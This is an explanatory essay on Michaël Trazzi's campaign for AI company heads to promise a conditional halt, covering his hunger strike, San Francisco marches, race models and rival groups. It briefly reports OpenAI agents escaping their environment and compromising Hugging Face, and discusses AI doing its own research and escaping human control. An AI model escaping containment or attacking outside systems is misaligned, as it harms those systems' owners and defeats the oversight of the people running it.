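# Michaël Trazzi's case against the AGI race and for a coordinated halt

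## Who Michaël Trazzi is and what he asks of the AI companies

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher and documentary maker from France, wants the head of each leading AI company to publicly promise to stop developing more powerful AI models if the other major developers do the same. He first put this demand to Google DeepMind in September 2025, while on hunger strike outside its London office. He has since taken it to the San Francisco offices of the leading companies through a campaign called Stop the AI Race. His proposal is a conditional pause. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an essay drawn from a conversation with Business Insider, he specified that he was not asking for a unilateral pause, in which one company halts whatever its rivals do.

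A frontier model is an AI model at or beyond the most capable level that exists at the time, so which models count changes from year to year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. OpenAI's definition, given in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Trazzi defines it as AI that can perform any economically valuable task a human can. His definition is broader ("any" rather than "most") but requires a little less skill, since the AI doesn't have to outperform humans.

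The race is the competition among companies, and between countries, to build more powerful AI first. The four companies that matter most to Trazzi's campaign are OpenAI (run by Sam Altman, maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Dario Amodei, Claude), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Gemini) and xAI (Elon Musk, Grok). By the summer of 2026, many people inside the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no lab could risk slowing down alone. Trazzi had designed his demand around that problem almost a year earlier.

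### From safety research to protest

Trazzi studied computer science and AI in Paris because he wanted to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. While at the Sorbonne, he and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They proposed making AGI safer by limiting its computing power and memory, or by building in deliberate mistakes, so that its abilities would not exceed human ones by several orders of magnitude. They surveyed the limits of human intellect to work out where to set the caps. Capping one machine's abilities is very different from an agreement among companies, but both rely on the idea that limiting capability can make AI safer.

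He went on to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, and also worked as an AI and software engineer, according to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025). He then moved into media with a podcast, The Inside View, where guests explain their own views on existential risk from AI, the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The episodes he recommends to newcomers include conversations with the researchers Neel Nanda and David Krueger, and with Katja Grace and Holly Elmore on governance. Krueger later joined Trazzi's marches.

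His largest piece of reporting was a 30-minute documentary about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to follow safety protocols. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi said that the AI companies had taken sides for reasons that were not obvious from outside. Anthropic, for example, was caught between safety-minded employees who wanted to support the bill and Amazon, one of its main investors, which had concerns about it.

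The film came out on YouTube on 5 May 2025. It took 27 weeks and cost $157,000, though Trazzi had planned on six weeks and $55,000. His *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem* reports about 20,000 views on YouTube and 100,000 on X. He regretted not explaining at the start what AI safety is and why anyone should care, since most viewers had never heard of the bill.

Four months later he was on hunger strike outside DeepMind. His reason was that people were describing an enormous danger but not acting as though they believed in it. He told Business Insider that the strike was "about aligning actions with beliefs".

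### The hunger strike of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began fasting before Trazzi did. On 1 September he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began living on water, electrolytes and vitamins. He had founded StopAI, a group that uses nonviolent civil resistance to seek a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. He had also fasted for about two weeks in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County over the climate.

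On his first day he left a letter for Amodei. He listed three demands for The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025): that Anthropic stop endangering lives through AI development, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain what gives him the right to risk other people's lives. The first demand would require Anthropic to stop whether or not OpenAI did.

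Trazzi, then 29, began a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office near King's Cross a few days later, in support of Reichstadter but with a different request. Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, reposted his opening statement, in which he urged everyone at DeepMind, from the directors to the staff, to do whatever they could to end the race. He specifically asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind will halt the development of frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so".

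Hassabis could have granted Trazzi's request in one sentence, and DeepMind would have carried on as before until its rivals made the same commitment. Reichstadter, by contrast, was asking Amodei to give up the business.

Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to fast alongside Trazzi. On Thursday 11 September, a little under a week in, Trazzi ended his fast. He explained on X that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop, and added that "the movement continues". Sheremet kept going. Two days later, he and Reichstadter spoke by video call in front of a reporter from the Standard. Reichstadter, by then on his thirteenth day, advised the younger man on supplements. Reichstadter meant to stay until Amodei agreed to meet him.

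Neither company responded to Business Insider's first request for comment, and Anthropic had still not replied publicly when the Standard published its article in the middle of the month. On 8 January 2026 Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary about the protest. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) offered the film as his answer to a critic who had doubted that the strike would do any good, and pointed to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and to support from employees inside DeepMind. This evidence, which comes from the protest's organiser, shows that the strike drew attention, but he had not yet obtained the statement he had asked for.

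Hassabis came closer to it later that month at Davos, where he said he would be open to a pause but named international coordination as a key bottleneck. Stop The AI Race (2026) concluded on its page for the next protest that "public pressure works." The organisers may be right, but the only evidence they gave there was the order of events, and Hassabis may have held that view all along.

### The San Francisco marches of 2026

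On Saturday 21 March, the campaign took the demand to three more companies. Marchers were to gather at Anthropic's office on Howard Street at noon, walk south to OpenAI in Mission Bay, go on to xAI in the Mission District, and finish with food in Dolores Park. The march was timed partly in response to Anthropic, which in February had removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models.

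Two days before the protest, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people and thought it would be the biggest AI safety protest in the United States so far. The local television reporter Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens". Both figures can be right, since Trazzi was forecasting turnout for the whole afternoon and Campbell was describing the first stop. The coalition included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI for many years, David Krueger of the group Evitable, and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. It also included people from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Humans First.

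Stop The AI Race (2026) announced the second march for 27 June but held it on 11 July. The marchers met at OpenAI, crossed the Fourth Street drawbridge to Anthropic, and ended at Google DeepMind, which replaced xAI on the route. Trazzi announced thirteen groups and hoped to bring back Soares, Krueger and Fithian as speakers.

The protest deliberately drew a mixed crowd. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who described the participants as "about half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups", jokingly calling the AI safety community a conspiracy. Mehta (2026), in *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, warned readers from that community to expect people who worried mainly about data centres' water use, or about chatbots and child suicide, and argued that a coalition has to work this way. Mehta also invited employees of the companies on the route, promising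 a legal, nonviolent march with a police escort. Mehta suggested that employees afraid of being singled out gather coworkers and agree to come only if the others did, a conditional commitment like the one Trazzi proposed to the chief executives.

The turnout on 11 July is uncertain. Four days before the march, Trazzi expected about 200 people. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed it for the local news site Mission Local and reported hundreds. The writer Robin Sloan, who took part, guessed "the low hundreds". These figures suggest the protest was bigger than the one in March but small for a large city. Turnout did not keep rising, and a weekday rally in September drew about two dozen people, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

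Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. He went to this one because the movement's demand was worded as an actual objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

### What the promise would cover

That objective has changed in its details since the first morning outside DeepMind.

| When | Addressed to | What would stop | On what condition | Source |
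|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, written statement | Hassabis | Developing frontier models | "all the other major AI companies agree to do so" | Remmelt |
| September 2025, interview | Hassabis | Releasing frontier models | The other frontier labs also stop releasing them | Business Insider |
| March 2026 | Musk, Altman, Amodei | Developing frontier models | Every other lab in the world "credibly does the same", with independent auditors | Stop The AI Race |
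| July 2026 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Developing "more powerful models" | "every other major AI company (and China) does the same" | Trazzi |

The biggest change is from "agree" to "credibly does". DeepMind's obligation would begin under the first wording once its rivals had agreed to stop, but under the March wording it begins only when they have stopped and can show it. This protects a company from a rival that signs and then cheats, so a cautious chief executive should find the promise easier to make. The obligation is also much harder to trigger, because outsiders or rivals need a way to verify that a developer has stopped. The March page assigned verification to independent auditors but did not explain how they would do it.

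Trazzi left "credibly" out of his July post, but this looks like shorthand. Sloan quoted the demand with the word still in it the day after the march.

Naming China in July changed the request less than it seems. In early 2026 the organisers described their earlier request to Hassabis as covering every lab in the world, "including in China and the US", and any major Chinese developer already falls under "every other lab in the world". Naming China explicitly answered the objection that American companies raise most readily, that a foreign rival would carry on without them. But China is a country, while the other parties to the promise are companies. Read literally, the July condition requires Beijing to act, or at least to let its companies stop, and no chief executive in San Francisco can arrange that. This makes the promise safer for a company to give, since the company is less likely ever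 to be bound by it.

In both of his conversations with Business Insider, Trazzi spoke of a commitment not to release more frontier models, while his written statements refer to developing them. Only the written version addresses his main fear, which is AI that automates research into its own successors. A company that promised only to stop releasing models could still build such a system and run it internally for months.

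If the demand is read as a ban on development, companies would have to stop training models more powerful than those that exist. Products already on sale, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, could stay online, and businesses could keep finding uses for them, which Sloan, repeating a common observation, thought would keep everyone busy for decades. Safety research could also continue, since studying a model or making it more reliable does not require building a stronger one. Further training can make an existing model considerably more capable, and on a plain reading that would count as developing a more powerful model, but none of the four wordings settles this. They also leave open how long the pause would last and what would have to happen before development resumed.

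Trazzi is asking company heads for a commitment to pause. Ahead of the July march, he objected that those who say they "expect" they would pause have not committed to anything.

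## Why Trazzi thinks the race is unsafe and a shared promise could stop it

Trazzi makes his case mostly in short statements, interviews and forum comments. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. AI that can do AI research could build ever more powerful successors without human oversight and escape human control.
2. Companies that fear falling behind their rivals cut back on safety.
3. No company will stop on its own while the others carry on.
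4. So the head of each company should promise to stop if the rest do.

Trazzi argues explicitly that automated AI research is dangerous and makes a case for the shared promise, but he mostly assumes that competition erodes safety and that nobody will stop alone. He came closest to linking the race with the danger in a forum comment that sorted people who worry about AI risk into three groups. The first group thinks the race is nearly impossible to stop, so they work on making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. The second focuses on stopping the race because "building superintelligence safely under current race dynamics seems nearly impossible". The third is unsure and wants both efforts to have enough resources. Trazzi said he was mapping a disagreement and did not expressly put himself in any group, though his campaigning fits best with the second.

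### AI that does AI research

In 2025 Trazzi feared a system that could build its own successors, and he gave Business Insider the example of an AI vastly better than any human at engineering viruses. He did not believe that existing models could directly cause a catastrophe, but he thought AI would more likely than not reach that stage before 2030. In a later forum comment he started from an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every five months. On that trend, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability by January 2028 and with 80% reliability by April 2029.

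AI research differs from month-long programming tasks, and it also needs computing power for experiments, which may run short once coding is fast. Trazzi has questioned how much a shortage would limit research, since companies could give it a bigger share of their computing power.

Anthropic shares his concern about speed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that automating AI research could by itself accelerate progress until the other dangers it lists, such as biological weapons, "develop very quickly". Earlier the same month, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

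But faster research does not by itself mean that people lose control of AI. They could in principle supervise an automated laboratory, and Trazzi mostly asserts that they would fail. In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident lends his claim some support. It was a much smaller failure than the one he fears, but it happened at one of the companies with the most experience running such systems.

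### Does competition weaken safety?

Automated research would be dangerous even if only one company were working on it. Trazzi's case against the race also depends on the claim that rivalry makes companies less careful. Anthropic's actions in February 2026 are the best real-world evidence for that claim.

Anthropic's policy had committed it since 2023 to pausing if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead,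 "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons besides competition in its announcement. It said that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND described one security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

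Anthropic weakened its promises about the future but left its existing safeguards unchanged. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy already let the company lower its safeguards if rivals were not meeting similar standards. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and reckless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen". So the episode shows a company giving up a safety commitment because it expected competitive pressure. That is less than Trazzi needs, but it is still quite damaging because Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy.

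The new policy also contains promises close to the one Trazzi wants. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their safety efforts and delay its own development until it can. It also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot show that its models are safe. Like the promise Trazzi wants, both depend on Anthropic's rivals, but they apply if the rivals are safe or far behind rather than if they stop.

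OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios, so it isn't quite true that no company will stop alone. But Trazzi's claim is about open-ended halts, which require a company to give up much more than a partial pause after an accident does.

### A model of the race

The theoretical case that racing erodes safety predates all of these companies' policies. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Oxford institute where Trazzi later worked, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

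Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

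Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. Against that, it adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

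*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or total safety if the formula comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises it to 67%. Halving the enmity between the original two teams instead lowers it to zero.

These results fit Trazzi's view, but they depend heavily on the assumptions that the first AI decides everything, only the winner's precautions matter, and safety always slows a team down. The model leaves out other reasons to be careful, such as having customers who pay for reliability. It also assumes that the teams act without any agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that better-coordinated teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, which is roughly what Trazzi is asking for.

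Surprisingly, they also find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if both teams know everything. This seems to weaken the campaign's case for putting auditors inside the companies. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh that points the other way. In that model, two firms choose how fast to advance, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. The results probably differ because the teams in the older model have no agreement to protect, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. Firms that are trying to hold back together need to see that the other is holding back too.

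Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) provide some evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, they paired participants in a game lasting at least five rounds. Each round, players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

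The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The evidence for the effect of being behind is weak, because it was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Everyone in the experiment was racing, so it can't show how much more safely people would act without a race. The setback also affected only the player who took the risks, while the disaster Trazzi fears would affect everyone.

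The most robust finding was how players responded to their opponent, and it supports Trazzi's case more than the finding in the title does. Players were more likely to switch to Safe if their opponent had just played Safe. If company heads behave like that, restraint could spread in the same way as recklessness.

### What a promise can change

How many companies stop depends on what a company could gain by racing while the others stop. The numbers below are made up for illustration and don't come from Trazzi. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to stop or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

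| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B stopping. Stopping is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Stopping is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* is above 1/2. This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to stop if it is confident enough that the other will. But if neither trusts the other, both could keep racing indefinitely, each getting 1 instead of 4.

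As the number of companies grows, it becomes harder for each one to be confident that all the others will stop. Suppose A has two rivals and a single holdout is enough to spoil the halt. If A thinks each rival has a 70% chance of stopping, and they decide independently, the chance that both stop is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. That is just too low, so A races even though it expects each rival individually to stop. With three rivals, A would have to be about 80% sure of each one.

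Suppose there are again two companies, but the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the world economy. Racing is now worth 1 + 4*p* and stopping is worth 4*p*, so each company should race whatever it expects the other to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the name Axios gave to the companies' situation in July 2026. More trust does not help, because racing is worth 1 more than stopping however likely the rival is to stop.

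A penalty of more than 1 for racing alone would bring that payoff below 4 and restore the assurance game. But if the penalty is only slightly above 1, the companies still need a great deal of trust. With a penalty of 1.5, A must be at least two-thirds sure that B will stop, and with a penalty of 2, the threshold returns to one half.

A promise can make the companies more confident in each other, but it can't change the payoffs much. Breaking a public promise would damage a company's reputation, and Williams and Freund note that some people did lose trust in Anthropic after it dropped its pause commitment. That loss is small compared with the benefit of winning the race. Trazzi's promise could be enough if the companies are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to impose a penalty.

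Theorists disagree about which game describes the race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is, because they all share the damage and it cancels out of the comparison between moving first and waiting. Fudenberg and Koh found instead that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The answer for real companies depends partly on what their leaders believe. A chief executive who thinks winning the race would probably kill everyone shouldn't assign racing alone a payoff of 5. A protest that persuaded company heads of this would change how they see the payoffs, which the promise alone can't do.

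Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and she asks why such rich and capable people could not agree on a mutual pause, bring in the others they need and work out how to enforce it. Her question is hard to answer if the obstacle is mistrust, since the four could simply talk, but talking won't remove the obstacle if it is temptation.

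### Who stops first?

Trazzi's promise can be read in two ways, and they work very differently.

Under the March wording, a company stops if every other lab "credibly does the same". Each company could read this as "We will stop once the others have stopped." OpenAI would then wait for Anthropic, Anthropic for Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and they could all keep racing for years without breaking a promise.

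Each company could instead promise to stop once every major developer has made the same promise. The promise would take effect for all of them when the last one signs, so none would have to stop first. Trazzi's original request to Hassabis, which depended on the other companies agreeing to stop, is closer to this version. So is his remark to Campbell in March that "we can enforce this pausing of AI" once everyone agrees, which puts agreement before enforcement.

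The self-activating version also deals with the 49% problem. A company that signs does not have to guess whether its rivals will sign too, because its promise binds it only if they do. It would stop alone only if another company signed and then cheated. To limit that risk, the companies could all stop on a fixed date and agree that any of them may resume if an auditor catches another one training a more powerful model. Because the halt would then depend on auditing, they would need a way to audit each other before they signed.

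### Would the condition ever be met?

While Trazzi was still on hunger strike, Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, objected that all the major companies were extremely unlikely to agree to halt unless the US government told them to. If he is right, a promise that depends on their agreement would probably never take effect. Samin suggested that Trazzi instead ask the companies to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

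Trazzi had already argued that his request was reasonable given Hassabis's public statements about AI safety, and that DeepMind might well grant it. This is a reason to expect DeepMind to make the promise, but it doesn't address Samin's doubt that the promise would lead to a halt.

Another participant, who was sceptical of the hunger strikes, replied that the commitment was a good demand because it carried almost no risk for DeepMind, since the others probably wouldn't agree. If DeepMind did, the campaign would gain a major publicity victory. Samin accepted that a statement would help communicate the company's position but still saw no practical value in the commitment itself.

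Samin is probably right that a halt would need a government behind it, at least if racing while others stop is as advantageous as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if Anthropic's problem is collective action, its own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. But the promise could make regulation easier to win, because a company that has publicly said it would stop if everyone else did would find it awkward to lobby against a law that stops everyone.

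The answers would also be informative. A chief executive who refuses a promise that binds the company only when every rival is bound too may not trust the rivals to keep it, or may want to race even if they stop. Acceptance is harder to interpret, because a company can sign without meaning it if it expects the condition will never be met.

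## How his position differs from PauseAI's and StopAI's

PauseAI and StopAI both want more than a conditional promise from company heads. PauseAI wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt to frontier development, and StopAI wants them to ban AGI permanently.

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". PauseAI thinks that experts are already worried, that the public already wants AI to slow down, and that the main obstacle is the race. The company with the best model can charge far more for it, and the leading country gains economic and strategic power, so neither companies nor countries can be expected to stop on their own. Trazzi starts from much the same incentives, but PauseAI concludes that the pause has to be international.

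It describes two ways to get there. One is a treaty, which a few countries would start and others would join, as happened with the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Those bans were easier to achieve because manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs and no country expected to get rich from blinding lasers.

The other way is through the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. This is a clever answer to the coordination problem, because a single company could halt everyone and no developer would have to trust its rivals. But AI companies could keep training for some time on the chips they already have. Google also designs its own chips, so stopping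 Nvidia would have less effect than stopping TSMC or ASML.

StopAI (2025) argued in a press release for a protest outside OpenAI's office that the people building AGI should have to show that it is safe, because nobody can undo human extinction. StopAI thinks they never can, because no experiment could show that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever. The group therefore wants governments to ban AGI permanently and shut down every project working towards it, including OpenAI.

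Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable when the harm would be irreversible, though hardly any technology could meet the standard of "forever". StopAI's argument concerns AI smarter than all of humanity, but its ban would cover AGI, which could fall well short of that under the OpenAI definition quoted in the press release. To justify banning AGI, StopAI needs something like Trazzi's claim that such systems would build far more capable successors.

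| | Trazzi | PauseAI | StopAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they ask | Heads of the leading AI companies; in September 2026, San Francisco's mayor and supervisors | Mainly governments, but also company heads and chip suppliers | Governments; Reichstadter also asked Anthropic directly |
| What triggers the halt | Every other major developer credibly stops | A treaty, or a halt by a key chip supplier | A government ban; Reichstadter set Anthropic no condition about its rivals |
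| What stops | Development of more powerful models | Frontier development worldwide | All projects working towards AGI, and OpenAI as a company |
| For how long | Not specified | Until it is safe and under democratic control | Permanently |
| Who enforces it | The companies, with independent auditors | Governments | Governments |
| Tactics | A hunger strike, then marches | Lobbying, protests, local groups, public information | Protests, blockades, a hunger strike |

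The groups are closer in practice than the table suggests. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) and several other organisations led more than 300 people through London to ask the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to match Hassabis's statement that he would support a pause in principle. Trazzi wants more than this, because supporting a pause in principle doesn't commit a company to anything. PauseAI described such support as a first step towards binding international regulation. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported that PauseAI members joined Trazzi's march in San Francisco three weeks later. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, spoke there. Trazzi's link with StopAI is more personal, since he regarded Reichstadter as an ally.

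### Should a company stop alone?

Elmore thinks a country should pause even if others don't. In a forum discussion, someone asked her why PauseAI's website told individual countries to pause right away if the goal was a global pause. She replied that "It is on every actor morally to do the right thing", though she still considered a global pause ideal. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she added that a pause by one country would make the world safer than no pause at all. She reasoned that if the United States stopped, its competitors would no longer have American frontier research to imitate and would need longer to work things out for themselves.

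Reichstadter took a similar view when he asked Amodei what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. If it is wrong to build something that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, it is still wrong when a competitor is building it too.

Trazzi's demand leaves this question open. A company that made the promise he asks for and kept racing because its rivals did would keep its word, but by Elmore's standard it would still be doing wrong.

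The main objection to stopping alone is that it could make the race worse. Another participant in Elmore's discussion argued that the closer the United States and China are when AI becomes really dangerous, the less time either can spare for safety. An American pause that China didn't join would use up the American lead. The participant supported international agreements to cut nuclear arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

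Someone else suggested three reasons a pause by one country might not make the race closer. The other country might pull far enough ahead that it could be careful, it might feel less rushed and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. The objector thought the first two were unlikely and saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to close and most of the slowdown to come early, when it would matter less.

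This exchange was about countries, and the objection is weaker when only one company stops. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be there, and the United States would keep most of its lead over China. But for the same reason, Anthropic's stopping would achieve less. Anthropic worries that less careful developers would then lead the field.

Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, had the opposite impression, that OpenAI would be less intent on automating AI research if Anthropic were less intent on it too. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for automated AI research.) If Raemon is right, one company's restraint would slow at least one of its rivals. This is only an impression, but a company that justifies staying in the race by its good influence on the others needs to show that it has that influence.

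In July 2026, 1,134 people in the AI industry, some of them heads of companies, signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories admitted no company or country would slow down unilaterally. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories' prediction is probably accurate, but a company can't excuse its failure to slow down by having predicted it.

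Someone could consistently believe that Anthropic ought to stop today and still ask it only for a conditional promise, since it is more likely to agree to that. Elmore, however, thinks that asking for less gets you less. She argued that campaigners should ask for everything they want "without pre-surrendering", because what counts as realistic depends partly on what the public says is realistic. She was defending an international moratorium, but her argument also counts against opening with a request for a conditional promise.

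### How soon should a pause begin?

Many people who favour a pause would rather have it later. Katja Grace, whose doubts about the difficulty of coordination came up earlier, answered four of their reasons in a forum post:

- **A late pause would give safety researchers more advanced AI to work with.** Grace replied that nobody can stop AI development at the exact second it becomes necessary. Braking takes time, and the danger keeps growing meanwhile.
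- **The world has only a few months of pausing to spend and should save them.** She thought that one pause would make the next one easier, since it would build the machinery and show that pausing is possible.
- **The public will turn against AI safety if a pause comes and no disaster was near.** She thought the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions change its course.
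- **Today's models are not dangerous.** Some are dangerous to some degree, she answered, and nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are. By the time everyone is sure, it will be very late to start.

Trazzi agreed with all of this and used his reply to invite readers to the July march.

Other readers were less convinced. One was about evenly split on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely. If the immediate risk was low, powerful interests could point out, probably correctly, that the pause had achieved little, and if only one country paused, China could catch up. Another doubted that doing something once always makes it easier to repeat, and gave the example of the 2020 pandemic restrictions, which many people remember with hostility and whose opponents have had years to organise.

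Trazzi's condition already covers China, but it also means the pause could not begin until the most reluctant developer agreed, which is hard to reconcile with his wish for a pause as soon as possible. A disappointing pause could still make people less willing to support a second one.

A different complaint was that "pause now" has no agreed meaning. It might mean a limit on the computing power used to train a model, or a ban on new data centres. Governments might also exempt their own security agencies, so the actual pause could be very different from the one its supporters intended. One reader asked what would have to happen before a pause could end.

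Elmore says, "You pause FIRST, then sort out the technical details." That could work for a company, which can stop a training run before the rules are settled. It is much harder with PauseAI's own treaty, because governments have to know what they are banning before they sign. PauseAI does say when its pause would end, although the word "safely" is open to dispute. StopAI's ban would be permanent, so it needs no end condition. Trazzi's halt has no stated end, and a company head would surely ask about that before signing.

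### Hunger strikes and hedged demands

While Trazzi was fasting outside DeepMind, Mikhail Samin criticised his tactics as well as his demand. Samin argued that a hunger strike can be powerful if the demand is just, the strategy is wise, people support it, and the target must either give in or look like a villain. He didn't think the strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind met these conditions.

Trazzi replied that the criticism applied mostly to Reichstadter's strike, and Samin agreed. Trazzi also said he had never presented Hassabis as a villain. Samin answered that a hunger strike is a poor tool for anyone who doesn't want the public to see its target as a villain for refusing.

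Samin has the stronger argument here. Trazzi spoke politely about Hassabis, but a hunger strike outside an office invites passers-by to blame whoever is inside. The modest demand may even have made this worse, because refusing to say one sentence is harder to defend than refusing to close a company. Others in the discussion saw nothing wrong with inviting blame. One asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing wrong, especially when the alleged wrong is risking human extinction.

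Trazzi's campaign turned to marches, while StopAI continued to use riskier methods. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested at least four people for blocking the front doors of its headquarters. Reichstadter was one of them (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Most of the movement is more cautious. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Trazzi cited much the same gap as the reason for his own fast in 2025.

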